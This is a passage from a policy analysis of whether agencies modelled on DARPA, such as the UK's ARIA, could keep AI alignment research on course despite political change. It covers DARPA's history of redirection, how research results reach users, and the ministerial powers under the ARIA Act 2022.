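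*Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the "ARPA Model"* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, recommends the model for research with a practical mission, on technologies at an early stage of improvement, in fields where it is hard to find support for good ideas. Alignment research seems to meet the first two conditions, and its less commercial parts probably meet the third. But three of these four researchers also wrote the main studies of managers described above, so the evidence comes from a small group. None of it tests whether managers' discretion protects a programme from a government with different priorities.

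### What short terms do to the agenda

The case for short terms is strong if the aim is to find new ideas. A manager with only a few years has good reason to start quickly, and new managers bring recent knowledge from laboratories and companies, whereas a permanent official might have left such places twenty years earlier.

The same turnover lets new leadership change the agenda without dismissing anyone. A quarter of the managers leave each year. If departures were random, about a third of the managers in post when a president took office would still be there four years later, and if every manager served exactly four years, none would. A director who wanted less work on alignment and more on capability could hire people with that interest, approve their proposals and wait for the other managers' terms to end.

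Short terms can slow a new director down at first, because managers hired under the previous leadership may have two or three years left and programmes already under way. Some people also return to the agency, such as Tyler McQuade, who first joined DARPA as a program manager in 2013 and has been its deputy director since August 2025. But the director can refuse to extend a programme or to approve its next phase, and a returning official has no duty to revive old priorities.

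An alignment programme would therefore need someone other than its program managers to keep it focused on its central problem. At DARPA the director does this, but the director's job is no more secure than a program manager's.

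## How often has politics redirected DARPA's research?

Presidents, members of Congress and their appointees have clearly intervened in DARPA's research about five times since 1958. Most of these interventions pushed the agency toward military work, its founding purpose, and usually away from research less connected to defence. DARPA's own directors have changed the agenda at least as much, generally without a vote or a public order.

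### Space and the Mansfield Amendment

In its first months the agency, then called ARPA, ran much of the American space programme. President Eisenhower and Congress wanted a civilian body to explore space, so they created NASA, which opened in October 1958 and took over ARPA's civil space projects. The following year the Pentagon handed most military satellites to the armed services. ARPA kept missile defence and nuclear test detection, and soon added materials science and computing.

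The space projects continued under their new owners, and one of them, the Saturn rocket, later took astronauts to the Moon. Craig Fields, who worked at DARPA from 1974 to 1990 and ended as its director, told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that large programmes split off from the agency every so often, and named missile defence and stealth as later examples. He regarded these losses as successes. That makes sense for an agency that exists to start things, but an alignment programme that split off could end up with an owner who had different goals for it.

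In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, tried to get the military out of academic science. The Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of that year's defence authorisation act, barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". His reasoning, according to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970), was that the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on the kind of basic research universities do, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian funder, would spend $277 million. He wanted the military figure cut to a quarter of the civilian one by the end of the 1971 fiscal year.

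The Pentagon's research chief first replied that the law would require no new kind of review. After Mansfield objected, the deputy defense secretary ordered project managers to justify every project in writing. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) that the army, navy and air force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit, and the air force gave up 26 nuclear physics projects.

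ARPA disqualified none of its projects. Its managers and program directors wrote the statements of military relevance together, sometimes with help from the contractors whose money was at stake. GAO's auditors doubted several of these statements. One project would spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural scientists, which the auditors thought was more a job for the NSF. ARPA's director, however, told Congress that no projects were disqualified because he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned the agency toward defence before the law existed.

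Both explanations are probably partly right, and neither suggests that the law's wording had much direct effect on ARPA. Under the same wording, the navy lost almost 9% of its basic research projects and ARPA lost none, because each organisation judged its own work. A law reserving an agency's money for alignment research would have the same weakness if the agency's staff decided what counted as alignment.

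Congress softened the wording a year later, but the amendment had some lasting effects. From January 1970 ARPA required every request for a new or extended project to include a section on military relevance. In 1972 the NSF took over ARPA's university materials laboratories, a programme that had grown to 12 contracts, according to the naval history site Station HYPO. The same year ARPA became DARPA, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a way to emphasise its national security mission.

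### AI under Heilmeier and in Strategic Computing

ARPA continued to support open-ended AI research after the Mansfield Amendment. That support changed more under George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975. He thought the AI laboratories had become used to steady funding without having to show how they would use it. J.C.R. Licklider, who had founded the agency's computing office and returned to run it, warned AI researchers that their work now needed a clear military use.

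In 1976 DARPA declined to fund a successor to its five-year speech-understanding programme. Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, had met most of the programme's targets, recognising sentences built from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Heilmeier kept funding AI but steered money toward uses such as analysing sonar signals and helping commanders handle information. AI researchers thus lost much of their freedom through an appointment, without legislators having to vote on AI, and Heilmeier could present the change as better management.

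DARPA's enthusiasm for AI returned with Strategic Computing, a programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and whose history Roland and Shiman tell in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent about $1 billion on it beyond its ordinary computing budget. Robert Kahn, the head of the computing office, wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together. Robert Cooper, the director, persuaded Congress to support the plan by proposing three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. President Reagan was increasing defence spending at the time, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had alarmed American officials.

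The programme paid for a lot of general research, including new work on speech recognition less than a decade after Heilmeier's cut. The political conditions of 1983 had helped AI researchers get this money, but Jacob Schwartz, a technical official who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready to deliver and cut its share sharply. Money moved toward computers with many processors working in parallel, and by 1993 a wider federal programme for high-performance computing had absorbed what remained.

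Fields made a similar judgement when he became director in 1989. He built a model that ranked national interests, with preventing a nuclear attack on the United States at the top, and worked down to the technologies that might serve them. He concluded that DARPA should spend more on materials because industry was already investing heavily in information technology. Nobody seems to have ordered this change, although Fields had started from defence needs.

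### The removal of Craig Fields

Fields lost his job in April 1990 after months of quarrels with senior officials in the first Bush administration. Under him, DARPA had invested $4 million of its $1.1 billion budget in Gazelle Microcircuits, a small Californian company that made gallium arsenide chips, in return for a share of the profits and royalties. Congress had authorised such deals. But news reports said the money had saved Gazelle from a Japanese takeover, and critics attacked the deal as industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen companies or industries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit* (1990).

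Officials told Fields that they would fire him unless he resigned or accepted another post. Physics Today traced the opposition to an influential White House group, including the chief of staff and the budget director, who objected to the government picking industrial winners. Fields had provoked them the year before by writing to the Commerce Department in favour of a Japanese-style policy and saying that "we need a national religious conversion".

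Eleven members of Congress from both parties demanded his reinstatement the next day, without success. He moved to a desk job at the Pentagon and within months was running a research consortium in Texas. DARPA kept paying Sematech, a joint project with semiconductor manufacturers, $100 million a year, because the White House tolerated help for an industry as a whole. So the administration replaced the director and discouraged one kind of investment but left most of the agency alone.

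Three years later, the Clinton administration took the opposite view and pushed for civilian technologies, until Congress put "Defense" back in the agency's name. Over six years, two presidents and then Congress had changed DARPA's role in civilian industry.

### Congress ends Total Information Awareness

Congress acted most directly in 2003. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DARPA had set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. Its best-known programme was Total Information Awareness, a plan to search data about ordinary people for terrorists. The office's research programmes had $137.5 million in fiscal year 2003, and the Pentagon asked for $169.2 million for 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

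Many members of Congress objected to the programme's threat to privacy. Congress first passed the Wyden amendment, which made further funding conditional on a report about the programme. DARPA replaced "Total" with "Terrorism" in the name, but this did not satisfy the critics. In September 2003, negotiators from both chambers removed the funding and directed that the office "be terminated immediately" (Congressional Record, 2003). They let four of its research projects continue at DARPA, two on wargaming, one on detecting biological attacks and one on processing speech and text in several languages.

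Much of the idea survived outside DARPA. The negotiators did not bar programs funded by the foreign intelligence budget from using data-processing and analysis tools, and Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) noted that comparable government research on data mining would continue. Congress could stop DARPA from pursuing the goal much more easily than it could stop the rest of the government.

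This episode is the hardest to describe as Congress returning DARPA to defence, since fighting terrorism was a defence goal. It is also the clearest case for letting politicians intervene. DARPA's freedom from outside review had helped the programme start, and elected representatives stopped it because they thought it endangered the public.

### The dispute over university computer science

Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, reduced the role of universities in its research, as Fuchs found in her study of the agency's chip programmes. Computer scientists made the same complaint about their own field, and the argument reached Congress in 2005. The briefing for House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005) set out DARPA's own figures:

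| Fiscal year | All DARPA computer science | Awarded to universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $546 million | $214 million | 39% |
| 2004 | $583 million | $123 million | 21% |

DARPA does not budget by academic field, so its staff had to classify projects one by one, and the totals are approximate. But a fall of $91 million is too large to attribute to how they classified projects.

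DARPA gave several reasons for the decline. It had made more of its research secret, especially in computer security, and universities generally do not do secret work. Universities' security funding fell from $20 million to $4 million. Congress's decision to end Total Information Awareness cost them about $11 million. Research on intelligent software had moved toward development, which reduced their funding by about $20 million more. These three changes add up to about half of the decline. DARPA also said that its work on high-performance computing had moved from research to building machines. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, reported that researchers took the explanation as a concession.

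Researchers also complained about the conditions attached to the remaining money. DARPA reviewed many projects every 12 to 18 months, which researchers considered too short for fundamental work. Some grants also excluded foreign graduate students, and Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of the network that became the internet, turned down DARPA's support because of this restriction.

Tether told the committee that he had made no decision to divert money from basic research. He said DARPA gave universities about $450 million a year directly across all subjects, and that they received another $75 million in 2003 as subcontractors to companies. He suggested that counting computer science alone was misleading because universities had moved toward projects combining several disciplines. He pointed to new work on computers that learn from their users, and to a $2 million prize for a driverless vehicle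 that could cross more than a hundred miles of desert.

Tether's figures are evidence against the charge that DARPA had turned against universities in general, but they are much weaker evidence against the charge about computer science, where he acknowledged that funding had shifted. He may well be right that nobody planned the whole change. Secrecy, wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and a director who wanted results could each have moved some of the money. Kahn, who had designed Strategic Computing, defended the new approach, telling the New York Times, "People think it should stay the same, but times have changed."

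The NSF could not easily fill the gap. Its computing budget was growing, but applications had more than doubled in four years, and it was approving only 16% of them. The White House science adviser, John Marburger, still thought the shift was reasonable because computer science had outgrown its early dependence on DARPA.

### DARPA in 2025 and 2026

DARPA has grown under President Trump's second administration, but more slowly than the rest of the defence budget. The president's 2027 request would raise DARPA's funding by 17% and, according to the Congressional Research Service, the whole department's by 44%, to $1.45 trillion. DARPA's share would therefore fall from about 0.43% to 0.35%. Fields thought that having a small share helped DARPA succeed, because a large organisation will gamble with a third of a percent of its money but never with most of it.

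DARPA's leadership changed with the presidency. Stefanie Tompkins, the director under President Biden, left in January 2025. Her successor, Stephen Winchell, had been chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI to analyse drone footage, and had also worked with a start-up on AI security. DARPA now describes its research as serving "our nation's warfighters". One of its six technical offices is again called the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name of Licklider's old computing office. In June 2026 the agency asked companies how the military could quickly replace satellites lost to weapons or debris (Smith, 2026, *DARPA Seeks Ideas to Rapidly Rebuild Lost Space Assets*).

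DARPA has funded work on trustworthy AI under presidents of both parties. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded research on systems whose decisions users could understand. Assured Autonomy funded research on how to gather evidence that learning machines, such as driverless vehicles, would stay within safe limits. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, is meant to produce mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. In 2025 DARPA started SABER, which builds teams of expert attackers to test AI systems meant for the battlefield.

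Some of this work overlaps with alignment research, particularly the search for guarantees. But each programme also has an obvious military justification, because commanders need to know when a system will fail and whether an enemy can fool it. A military case is harder to make for studying whether a general-purpose model hides its aims from its developers, though armed forces that depend on such models may eventually want to know.

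### Two readings of the record

DARPA's history can support the view that a government agency can stay independent for decades. In its 68 years it has kept its program managers, short appointments and willingness to fail. Fields said that it proposed most of its own work and rarely received instructions. In his experience, Congress largely provided the money he asked for, and members seldom pressed him to help their constituents. He also said that DARPA had "never been politicized", meaning that nobody became director for political reasons. That may be true, but an administration had removed Fields himself over a disagreement about policy.

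A less flattering reading is that DARPA lasted because it kept serving defence and changed its agenda whenever defence priorities changed. Eric Gilliam, who writes about the agency's history, stresses that it is closely tied to both the military and Washington and depends on outside laboratories. Fields himself thought DARPA benefited "tremendously" from having the Defense Department as a customer, because that kept it grounded.

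The best test would be a case where DARPA kept funding something for years after its superiors lost interest. ARPA's open-ended AI research comes closest. It survived the Vietnam War and the Mansfield Amendment, but only until a new director wanted military results. Fields showed foresight in starting a programme on biological technology long before most officials took the threat of biological attack seriously, but he was anticipating a military need and could defend the work in those terms.

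The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, as long as it is not taken to mean that DARPA waits for orders. Its managers have been free to choose how to serve defence, but much less free to pursue other goals. The agency's purpose has stayed stable largely because every administration since 1958 has wanted better military technology. Alignment research has no comparable record of political demand, and an agency with DARPA's structure would not create that demand by itself.

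## Do the users of an agency's results end up steering its research?

Users influence an agency's research mainly because its managers look for work that somebody will take over. This influence is weaker at DARPA than its reputation suggests, because the armed forces often do not want what it produces. ARIA does not supply a military and relies more on investors and start-ups. An alignment programme would also need users, and the organisations best placed to use its results want quite different things.

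### How a result leaves DARPA

DARPA has no factories or troops, so an invention stops at the prototype unless another organisation adopts it. Two former directors, Arati Prabhakar and Stefanie Tompkins, told Parliament how the agency handles this, in evidence published as the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025).

While designing a programme, DARPA's staff ask who would take the next step if it worked. They then involve that organisation early, so that it can learn what it needs and decide in time whether to adopt the result. Meanwhile, the teams build prototypes, which takes them further than most publicly funded research. Prabhakar said that work funded by the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health usually ends with a published paper, often long before an investor could use it. People in the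 field call the gap between publication and investment the valley of death.

The next organisation does not have to be a buyer. The National Science Foundation spread DARPA's internet technology to researchers across the country, and the National Institutes of Health helped develop mRNA vaccines further after DARPA had funded the first ones tested in people.

DARPA tries not to let future users share the cost at the start. Tompkins explained that outside funders become reluctant to let the agency stop a failing programme. This limits what users can demand, but they can still influence which programmes begin, because a manager with about four years to show results has good reason to prefer an idea with an obvious user. Strategic Computing, with its three military demonstrations, was one such idea.

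Both former directors laughed at the idea that the Defense Department readily buys what DARPA invents. Prabhakar said it sometimes took enormous effort to get the department to do anything, and that radical inventions were the hardest to adopt. She blamed the incentives of most Pentagon officials, who suffer if something goes wrong and gain nothing from a risk that pays off. According to Tompkins, a significant number of DARPA's 200 to 300 active programmes have no clear commercial future, and often the military customers "actively do not want it". These accounts suggest that DARPA's managers can resist their users if the director supports them. Former directors have some reason to portray their agency as bold, but admitting that customers often reject its work does not flatter it.

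### HACMS, from demonstration to slow adoption

Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, started DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its researchers wanted to build software for drones, helicopters and cars that hackers could not break into remotely. They used formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program has certain properties, such as never writing to the wrong part of memory.

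*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. One pair was a small open-source drone that everyone could study and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Researchers tried out their tools on the drone, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, whose details were restricted. The programme therefore had a route to a real military vehicle from the beginning.

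A team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to the documents and source code. They connected to the drone in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The researchers then rewrote much of the drone's software in new programming languages that ruled out common memory errors, and proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. After 16 months the hackers got another six weeks and could not break in. The new drone had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but had lost some functions, including about a fifth of its ability to follow a route by GPS.

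Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the hackers also failed in every later test of the rebuilt vehicles. By then the researchers were even letting the hackers run their own code on the computer that handled the vehicle's communications. A small operating-system core called seL4, which its designers had proved correct, kept that code in a separate section with the camera software, away from anything critical. Engineers could therefore secure an existing vehicle without rewriting all its software. Anyone who already owned a fleet would want that, so in this case working toward a user's needs probably improved the research without changing its purpose.

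According to ARIA, two test pilots flew the helicopter in 2014 while hackers tried and failed to take control of it. Adoption was slow. Researchers began working with a wider group of transition partners only in the final phase. In 2018 Congress told the Defense Department to study HACMS's methods, but did not tell it to use them. The researchers had put the drone's code online for anyone to use, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) reports that its autopilot "has not seen widespread adoption". It also notes that the proofs do not protect against a harmful command that follows the rules.

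ARIA gives a more positive account, saying that some of the world's largest technology companies now use the HACMS approach and that DARPA has named it the agency's most influential programme of the decade. ARIA made these claims while announcing Fisher's appointment, and it named none of the companies. Both accounts could be right, since engineers can adopt a method without using the software that first demonstrated it. But HACMS took years to come into use even with a cooperative manufacturer and a spectacular test, and an alignment method would often have neither.

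### Investors as customers

ARPA-E has no built-in government buyer, because the Department of Energy does not buy most of the batteries and power plants that ARPA-E tries to improve. ARPA-E therefore depends on utilities, manufacturers and investors. This probably leaves it freer from any one department's wishes but more dependent on what will sell.

The lack of a government buyer may matter less when a technology has other customers. Prabhakar said government purchases were essential to the early aerospace and semiconductor industries but not to smartphones or biotechnology, which could sell to consumers or patients. Most alignment research has neither kind of market.

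ARIA also has to find users outside government. Its programmes are temporary, and in ARIA's *100 days in* (2026) Fisher says the question for each is "who comes onto the field next?" She has asked every programme director to write an "impact maximisation plan" for getting results into use.

ARIA also pays outside organisations, which it calls activation partners, to help researchers start companies, build equipment and find investors. ARIA's *Meet our Activation Partners* (2024) announced the first nine, chosen from nearly 200 proposals. They included two American venture capital firms, an engineering consultancy in Sheffield and Google DeepMind, which receives no money from the arrangement. In April 2026, ARIA's *Activation Partners Request for Proposals* (2026) offered £100 million over three years for up to ten more, with a strong emphasis on using AI to speed up science. That is about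 £33 million a year, more than a fifth of ARIA's total spending in the year to March 2026.

*One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports some early results. Fifty Years, one of the venture capital firms, ran a programme for 86 scientists and engineers, who founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million. One participant arrived convinced that investors would never back their idea, learned to "pivot their narrative" and has since raised over £1 million. Shah, who works for ARIA, presents this as a success, and it may well be one. But he does not say whether the research changed along with the pitch, which matters if the aim is to keep research on its original problem.

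Convergent Research, an American non-profit, is one partner that isn't looking for a business. It sets up temporary organisations to build tools and data for other scientists, and ARIA has selected two such teams for funding. ARIA's sponsoring department, DSIT, has put an extra £5 million into another partner's scheme that places AI researchers in science laboratories, doubling the number of placements. The scheme seems worthwhile, but by topping up the parts of ARIA's work it likes, the department can influence the agency without giving it orders.

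### The dispute over American partners

Fisher defended these arrangements before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 8 September 2026. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of the partners were based in the United States when ARIA is supposed to benefit the British economy. He feared they would become "acquisition partners" and pass the best of ARIA's intellectual property to investors abroad, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

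Fisher replied that the partners had agreed to set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She did not see a huge risk, and said it was more important that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investment came from. She thought keeping companies in Britain was a job for the country's whole research and investment system as well as ARIA.

Her answer addresses only part of Drayson's objection. ARIA's conditions cover where the partners work, but Drayson also worried about who would later own the companies. The April call for new partners was slightly looser than Fisher's description, since it required only that most of the funded work take place in Britain. Two weeks after the hearing, ARIA introduced five more partners, one of them at the University of Edinburgh.

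The American evidence partly supports Drayson. Under Tompkins, DARPA paired start-ups with experienced entrepreneurs to help them find American and other Western investors, because the Pentagon probably could not use a technology that ended up in Chinese hands. She counted about $1.1 billion of private investment over four years, none of it from adversaries. But Prabhakar warned the same committee that no government could guarantee to keep the benefits at home, and that strict control of intellectual property could hold companies back.

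Replacing the American partners with British ones would do little to prevent redirection. A venture capital firm in London also needs something to sell, so it would favour many of the same projects.

### Who would use alignment research?

Four kinds of organisation are likely to want the results of alignment research. The preferences in this table are inferred from the work each one does.

| Likely user | Would want more of | Would want less of |
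|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models | Cheap ways to make models follow instructions and resist misuse | Methods that make models slower, and findings that could delay a product |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Systems that work reliably in the field and resist enemy tampering | Open publication, and limits on how they may use a system |
| Regulators | Repeatable tests with a clear pass mark | Theory that an inspector cannot apply |
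| AISI | Tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control in current models | Slow work on systems that nobody has built yet |

The AI companies are the most important users, because a method for aligning advanced models does little good until their developers adopt it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to test whether AI could help people defend software, gives some idea of what these companies want. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft gave competitors free access to their models. Tompkins said the companies wanted access to talented people and the resulting technology for their own defence, and were not acting out of goodness. When Drayson asked how to get similar cooperation on AI's harms to society, Prabhakar talked mainly about enforcing laws against fraud and discrimination.

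One competition is weak evidence, but it fits what we would expect. Companies will readily help with research that protects them from outsiders, and they have less reason to help with research that could count against their own products, such as a demonstration that a widely used safety method fails. They can also attract the people who run public programmes. For example, Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair shortly before the September hearing because of a senior role at Anthropic.

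Defence agencies have more money than most other public users and a strong interest in reliability, so they might pay for work like HACMS. But they would probably direct it toward particular weapons and keep some of it secret. Secrecy would shut out many alignment researchers, who work in universities or publish openly, much as it shut researchers out of DARPA's computer security work.

### A regulator as the customer

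A regulator or public evaluator could steer research toward safety, because its job is to find out what is wrong with a product. A regulator with legal powers can also make other organisations want the research. For example, a company that must show a model is safe before releasing it needs good ways to do so.

The history of car hacking, which Fisher and colleagues tell as background to HACMS, suggests how much such pressure matters. Academics showed in 2010 that an attacker plugged into a car could replace the software on all its computers, and in 2011 that this was possible without touching the car. They did not name the model because they thought the whole industry had the same weaknesses. In 2015 two other researchers took remote control of a Jeep while a reporter was driving it on a highway. Their attack revealed nothing fundamentally new, but it gave a manufacturer a public problem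 with a named product and led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. A regulator could create that kind of pressure without waiting for a public attack.

Relying on a regulator has several problems. A company that has to pass a test may train its model to pass that test, and researchers may spend their time refining the test and neglect the failures it misses. Regulators also need methods they can use now, which would pull researchers away from work on systems several generations ahead. An evaluator that depends on companies for access to their models has a reason not to embarrass those companies.

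Political change can also redirect research by changing the agency that uses its results. The American institute, for example, became CAISI and took on the new job of opposing foreign regulation. If an alignment programme had relied on that institute to use its results, the programme's managers would have had a reason to change direction too, even with their own law and budget unchanged. AISI would be a better user in one respect, because its staff would value evidence that a model is dangerous. But a minister changed AISI's public remit in a speech, so a programme with AISI as its only user would face the same risk.

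### The case for accepting some pull

Research without a user is often ignored, and an alignment programme that avoided all users could produce results that protect nobody. Prabhakar thinks that parts of American science have withdrawn too far from practical use. Tompkins, now a university provost, blames promotion rules that count papers because papers are easy to count. Such rules create incentives even for researchers who answer only to each other.

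Pursuing a possible use can also rescue a failing programme. Fisher describes a DARPA manager who realised that his attempt to make synthetic blood would not work, but that the technology might allow much faster vaccine production. He funded a small project at Moderna, which later made an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. According to Prabhakar, the vaccine specialists who would eventually need the technology were extremely sceptical of it at first. If DARPA had required their support in advance, it might never have paid for the work.

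An alignment programme could copy DARPA by bringing in several users early, refusing their money at the start and reserving part of its budget for research that none of them wants yet. Somebody would still have to defend that reserved money when users complained or ministers wanted quicker results.

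## What does the ARIA Act put beyond ministers' reach, and what does it leave them?

British ministers have no general power to choose ARIA's projects, and they cannot dissolve the agency by regulation before 24 February 2032. But they control its budget, appoint its chair and most of its board, and can give it binding orders in the interests of national security. The law does not commit ARIA to AI safety or any other field. It therefore protects ARIA's existence for a while and its day-to-day autonomy fairly well, but gives almost no protection to any particular line of research.

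These rules come mainly from the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. A separate framework document, agreed between ARIA and its sponsoring department, adds detail but has no legal force. The Act gives most of the government's powers over ARIA to "the Secretary of State", a cabinet minister who runs a department, currently the technology secretary.

### A corporation outside the Crown

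ARIA is a corporation that can own property and employ people in its own name. It is not a servant or agent of the Crown (the legal term for the central state), so a minister cannot run it as part of a department. Peter Kyle could instruct AISI to test foreign AI models because it belonged to his department. He would have needed a specific power in the Act to give ARIA the same instruction.

This separation has limits. The Act does not name a department, so a prime minister can make a different minister responsible for ARIA without changing the law. ARIA's first sponsor was the business department, and DSIT took over in 2023. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* also applies the Treasury's rules on public money to ARIA, with some agreed exceptions.

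### Functions that cover almost any research

Section 2 lets ARIA carry out or fund scientific research, and develop, use and share scientific knowledge. "Science" here includes technology and the social sciences. The work can take place abroad, and ARIA can pay for it through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies.

Under section 2(6), ARIA must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. This duty is weak because ARIA must consider these benefits but does not have to show that each project delivers them. It can also choose among them. ARIA could justify an alignment programme on grounds of quality of life, then replace it with a programme to build more powerful AI on grounds of economic growth, and it would still comply with section 2(6).

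The framework document leans more towards growth and security. Under it, ARIA should pay particular attention to how the intellectual property from its research will benefit Britain's "prosperity and security". That passage does not mention quality of life.

Opposition politicians tried to give ARIA a core mission. The UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2021) includes a proposal from Baroness Chapman of Labour and Lord Fox of the Liberal Democrats that ARIA's first mission be to help Britain reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions. Once the country had met that target, ministers would have set new missions every five years, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Research Professional News reported that MPs had already voted down changes to ARIA's mission in June 2021. The Act contains no mission.

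The government wanted to leave the choice of field to ARIA. In *Grand Committee* (2021), from Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the business minister Lord Callanan explained that ministers already had other ways to direct research money towards national priorities. Lord Vaizey, a former minister, worried that ARIA would struggle to find a purpose without a sector to serve. He noted that the Americans had created new agencies to apply the DARPA model to energy and intelligence.

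Vaizey's argument applies well to alignment, since an agency with a legal duty to work on alignment could not drop it for something more fashionable. But Chapman and Fox's wording would eventually have given ministers a regular opportunity to replace one mission with another. A mission would protect alignment research much better if changing it required a new Act.

In April 2023, two months after publishing the framework document, the government added climate change to it anyway, in a sentence about ARIA having regard to its projects' contribution to climate targets (UK government, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement*, 2023). The addition was mild and explicitly preserved ARIA's freedoms, but it shows that a government can introduce a new goal without a vote in Parliament. A later government could propose a similar sentence about making Britain a leader in AI. ARIA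 would have to agree, but it would be negotiating with the department that funds it.

### Permission to fail

Section 3 lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. Amanda Solloway, then science minister, told MPs that ARIA would probably achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full, and that she expected it to support work that had not necessarily gone through peer review (Hansard, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Fifth sitting)*, 2021).

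Labour wanted the minister to publish the number and value of the projects that ARIA ended each year because they had failed. Chi Onwurah, Labour's science spokesperson, thought this would help the public accept failure and discourage ministers from abandoning ARIA's chief executive after the first failure. Solloway replied that annual counts could discourage risk-taking, because a project might look like a failure after a year and still succeed later (Hansard). Solloway's argument seems especially strong for theoretical work on alignment.

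Section 3 is weaker than ARIA and DSIT sometimes suggest. ARIA's chair wrote in its latest annual report that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk, and the framework document refers to a "statutory responsibility" to tolerate risk. But Parliament wrote only that ARIA "may" give weight to risky research. A cautious board could stop funding such work without breaking section 3. The section is mainly useful as a defence when auditors or MPs treat a failed project as a waste of money.

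### Who chooses the programmes?

Ministers can direct how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, allocates its money. Solloway told MPs that the government had left this power out of the ARIA Act because ARIA should make its own funding decisions. A minister who disliked one of ARIA's alignment projects would therefore have no general power to cancel it.

The framework document is more explicit: "Decisions on the programme portfolio will be set by ARIA, not ministers". People with relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. ARIA also controls the timing and content of its announcements, though it tries to give DSIT advance notice of major ones.

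However, ARIA could not enforce these promises the way it could enforce a right in the Act. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Conservative, proposed a clause requiring the minister to have regard to the need to protect ARIA's independence, but the final Act has no such duty. The framework document was due for review by January 2026, and in July 2026 ARIA was still citing the version from February 2023. The promises therefore seem to still apply, but a revised document could weaken them.

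Ministers and officials also have several ways to tell ARIA what they want:

- DSIT's officials can take a minister's concerns to ARIA's board, ask for an explanation and seek assurances that ARIA has acted.
- The technology secretary and DSIT's director general for science each meet the chair at least twice a year to discuss ARIA's performance.
- The director general evaluates the chair every year, and attended three of the board's four meetings in 2025/26 as an observer.
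- A forum meets twice a year to turn the policy priorities of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments into scientific challenges for ARIA's leaders to consider.

None of this gives officials a vote on ARIA's programmes. Public bodies normally talk to their sponsoring departments, and the people running a good alignment programme would want to know what the government was worried about. But a chair who wanted another term or a larger budget could easily work out which programmes ministers preferred.

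### Grants, conditions and information

Section 4 allows the minister to make grants to ARIA but does not set an amount. The £800 million that ministers originally promised does not appear in the Act. DSIT sets ARIA's budget each year, and Parliament approves it as part of the department's spending. ARIA loses any grant money it has not drawn by the end of the financial year, so it cannot save much to continue its research when its budget is cut.

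The minister can also attach conditions to the grants, including a requirement to repay them. Solloway said the conditions would set broad limits, such as a cap on one type of activity, and that ARIA would choose freely within them. But the Act does not restrict conditions to this purpose, so a later minister might try to reserve half the grant for AI hardware. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as a condition or reject it as a way around Parliament's decision not to let ministers direct ARIA's spending. ARIA might also be reluctant to sue its main funder.

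The framework document also reduces financial control by requiring ARIA to clear only one business case with the Treasury for its first multi-year settlement, so officials could not reconsider each new programme. The arrangement covered only that settlement, and a long alignment programme would need it to continue.

Under section 6, ARIA must give the minister any information needed for the minister's functions, such as deciding ARIA's funding. This applies even if ARIA has promised confidentiality, although data protection law and legal privilege still limit what it must disclose. If an AI company gave ARIA's researchers private details of a model, a minister might therefore be able to see them.

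Solloway pointed out that the minister can demand a strategy and delivery plan from UKRI but has no such power over ARIA under the Act. The framework document partly fills this gap by requiring ARIA to produce a three-year strategy and an annual plan, though ARIA decides what goes into them. It also gives DSIT a right of access to "all records and personnel". This is broader than section 6 of the Act, whose wording covers only information.

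### National-security directions

Section 5 gives the minister the most direct power over ARIA. The minister can give ARIA directions about "the exercise of its functions" if the minister considers them "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The threshold is low, because a direction can be expedient without being necessary. ARIA must comply, and the minister doesn't need approval from Parliament or a judge first.

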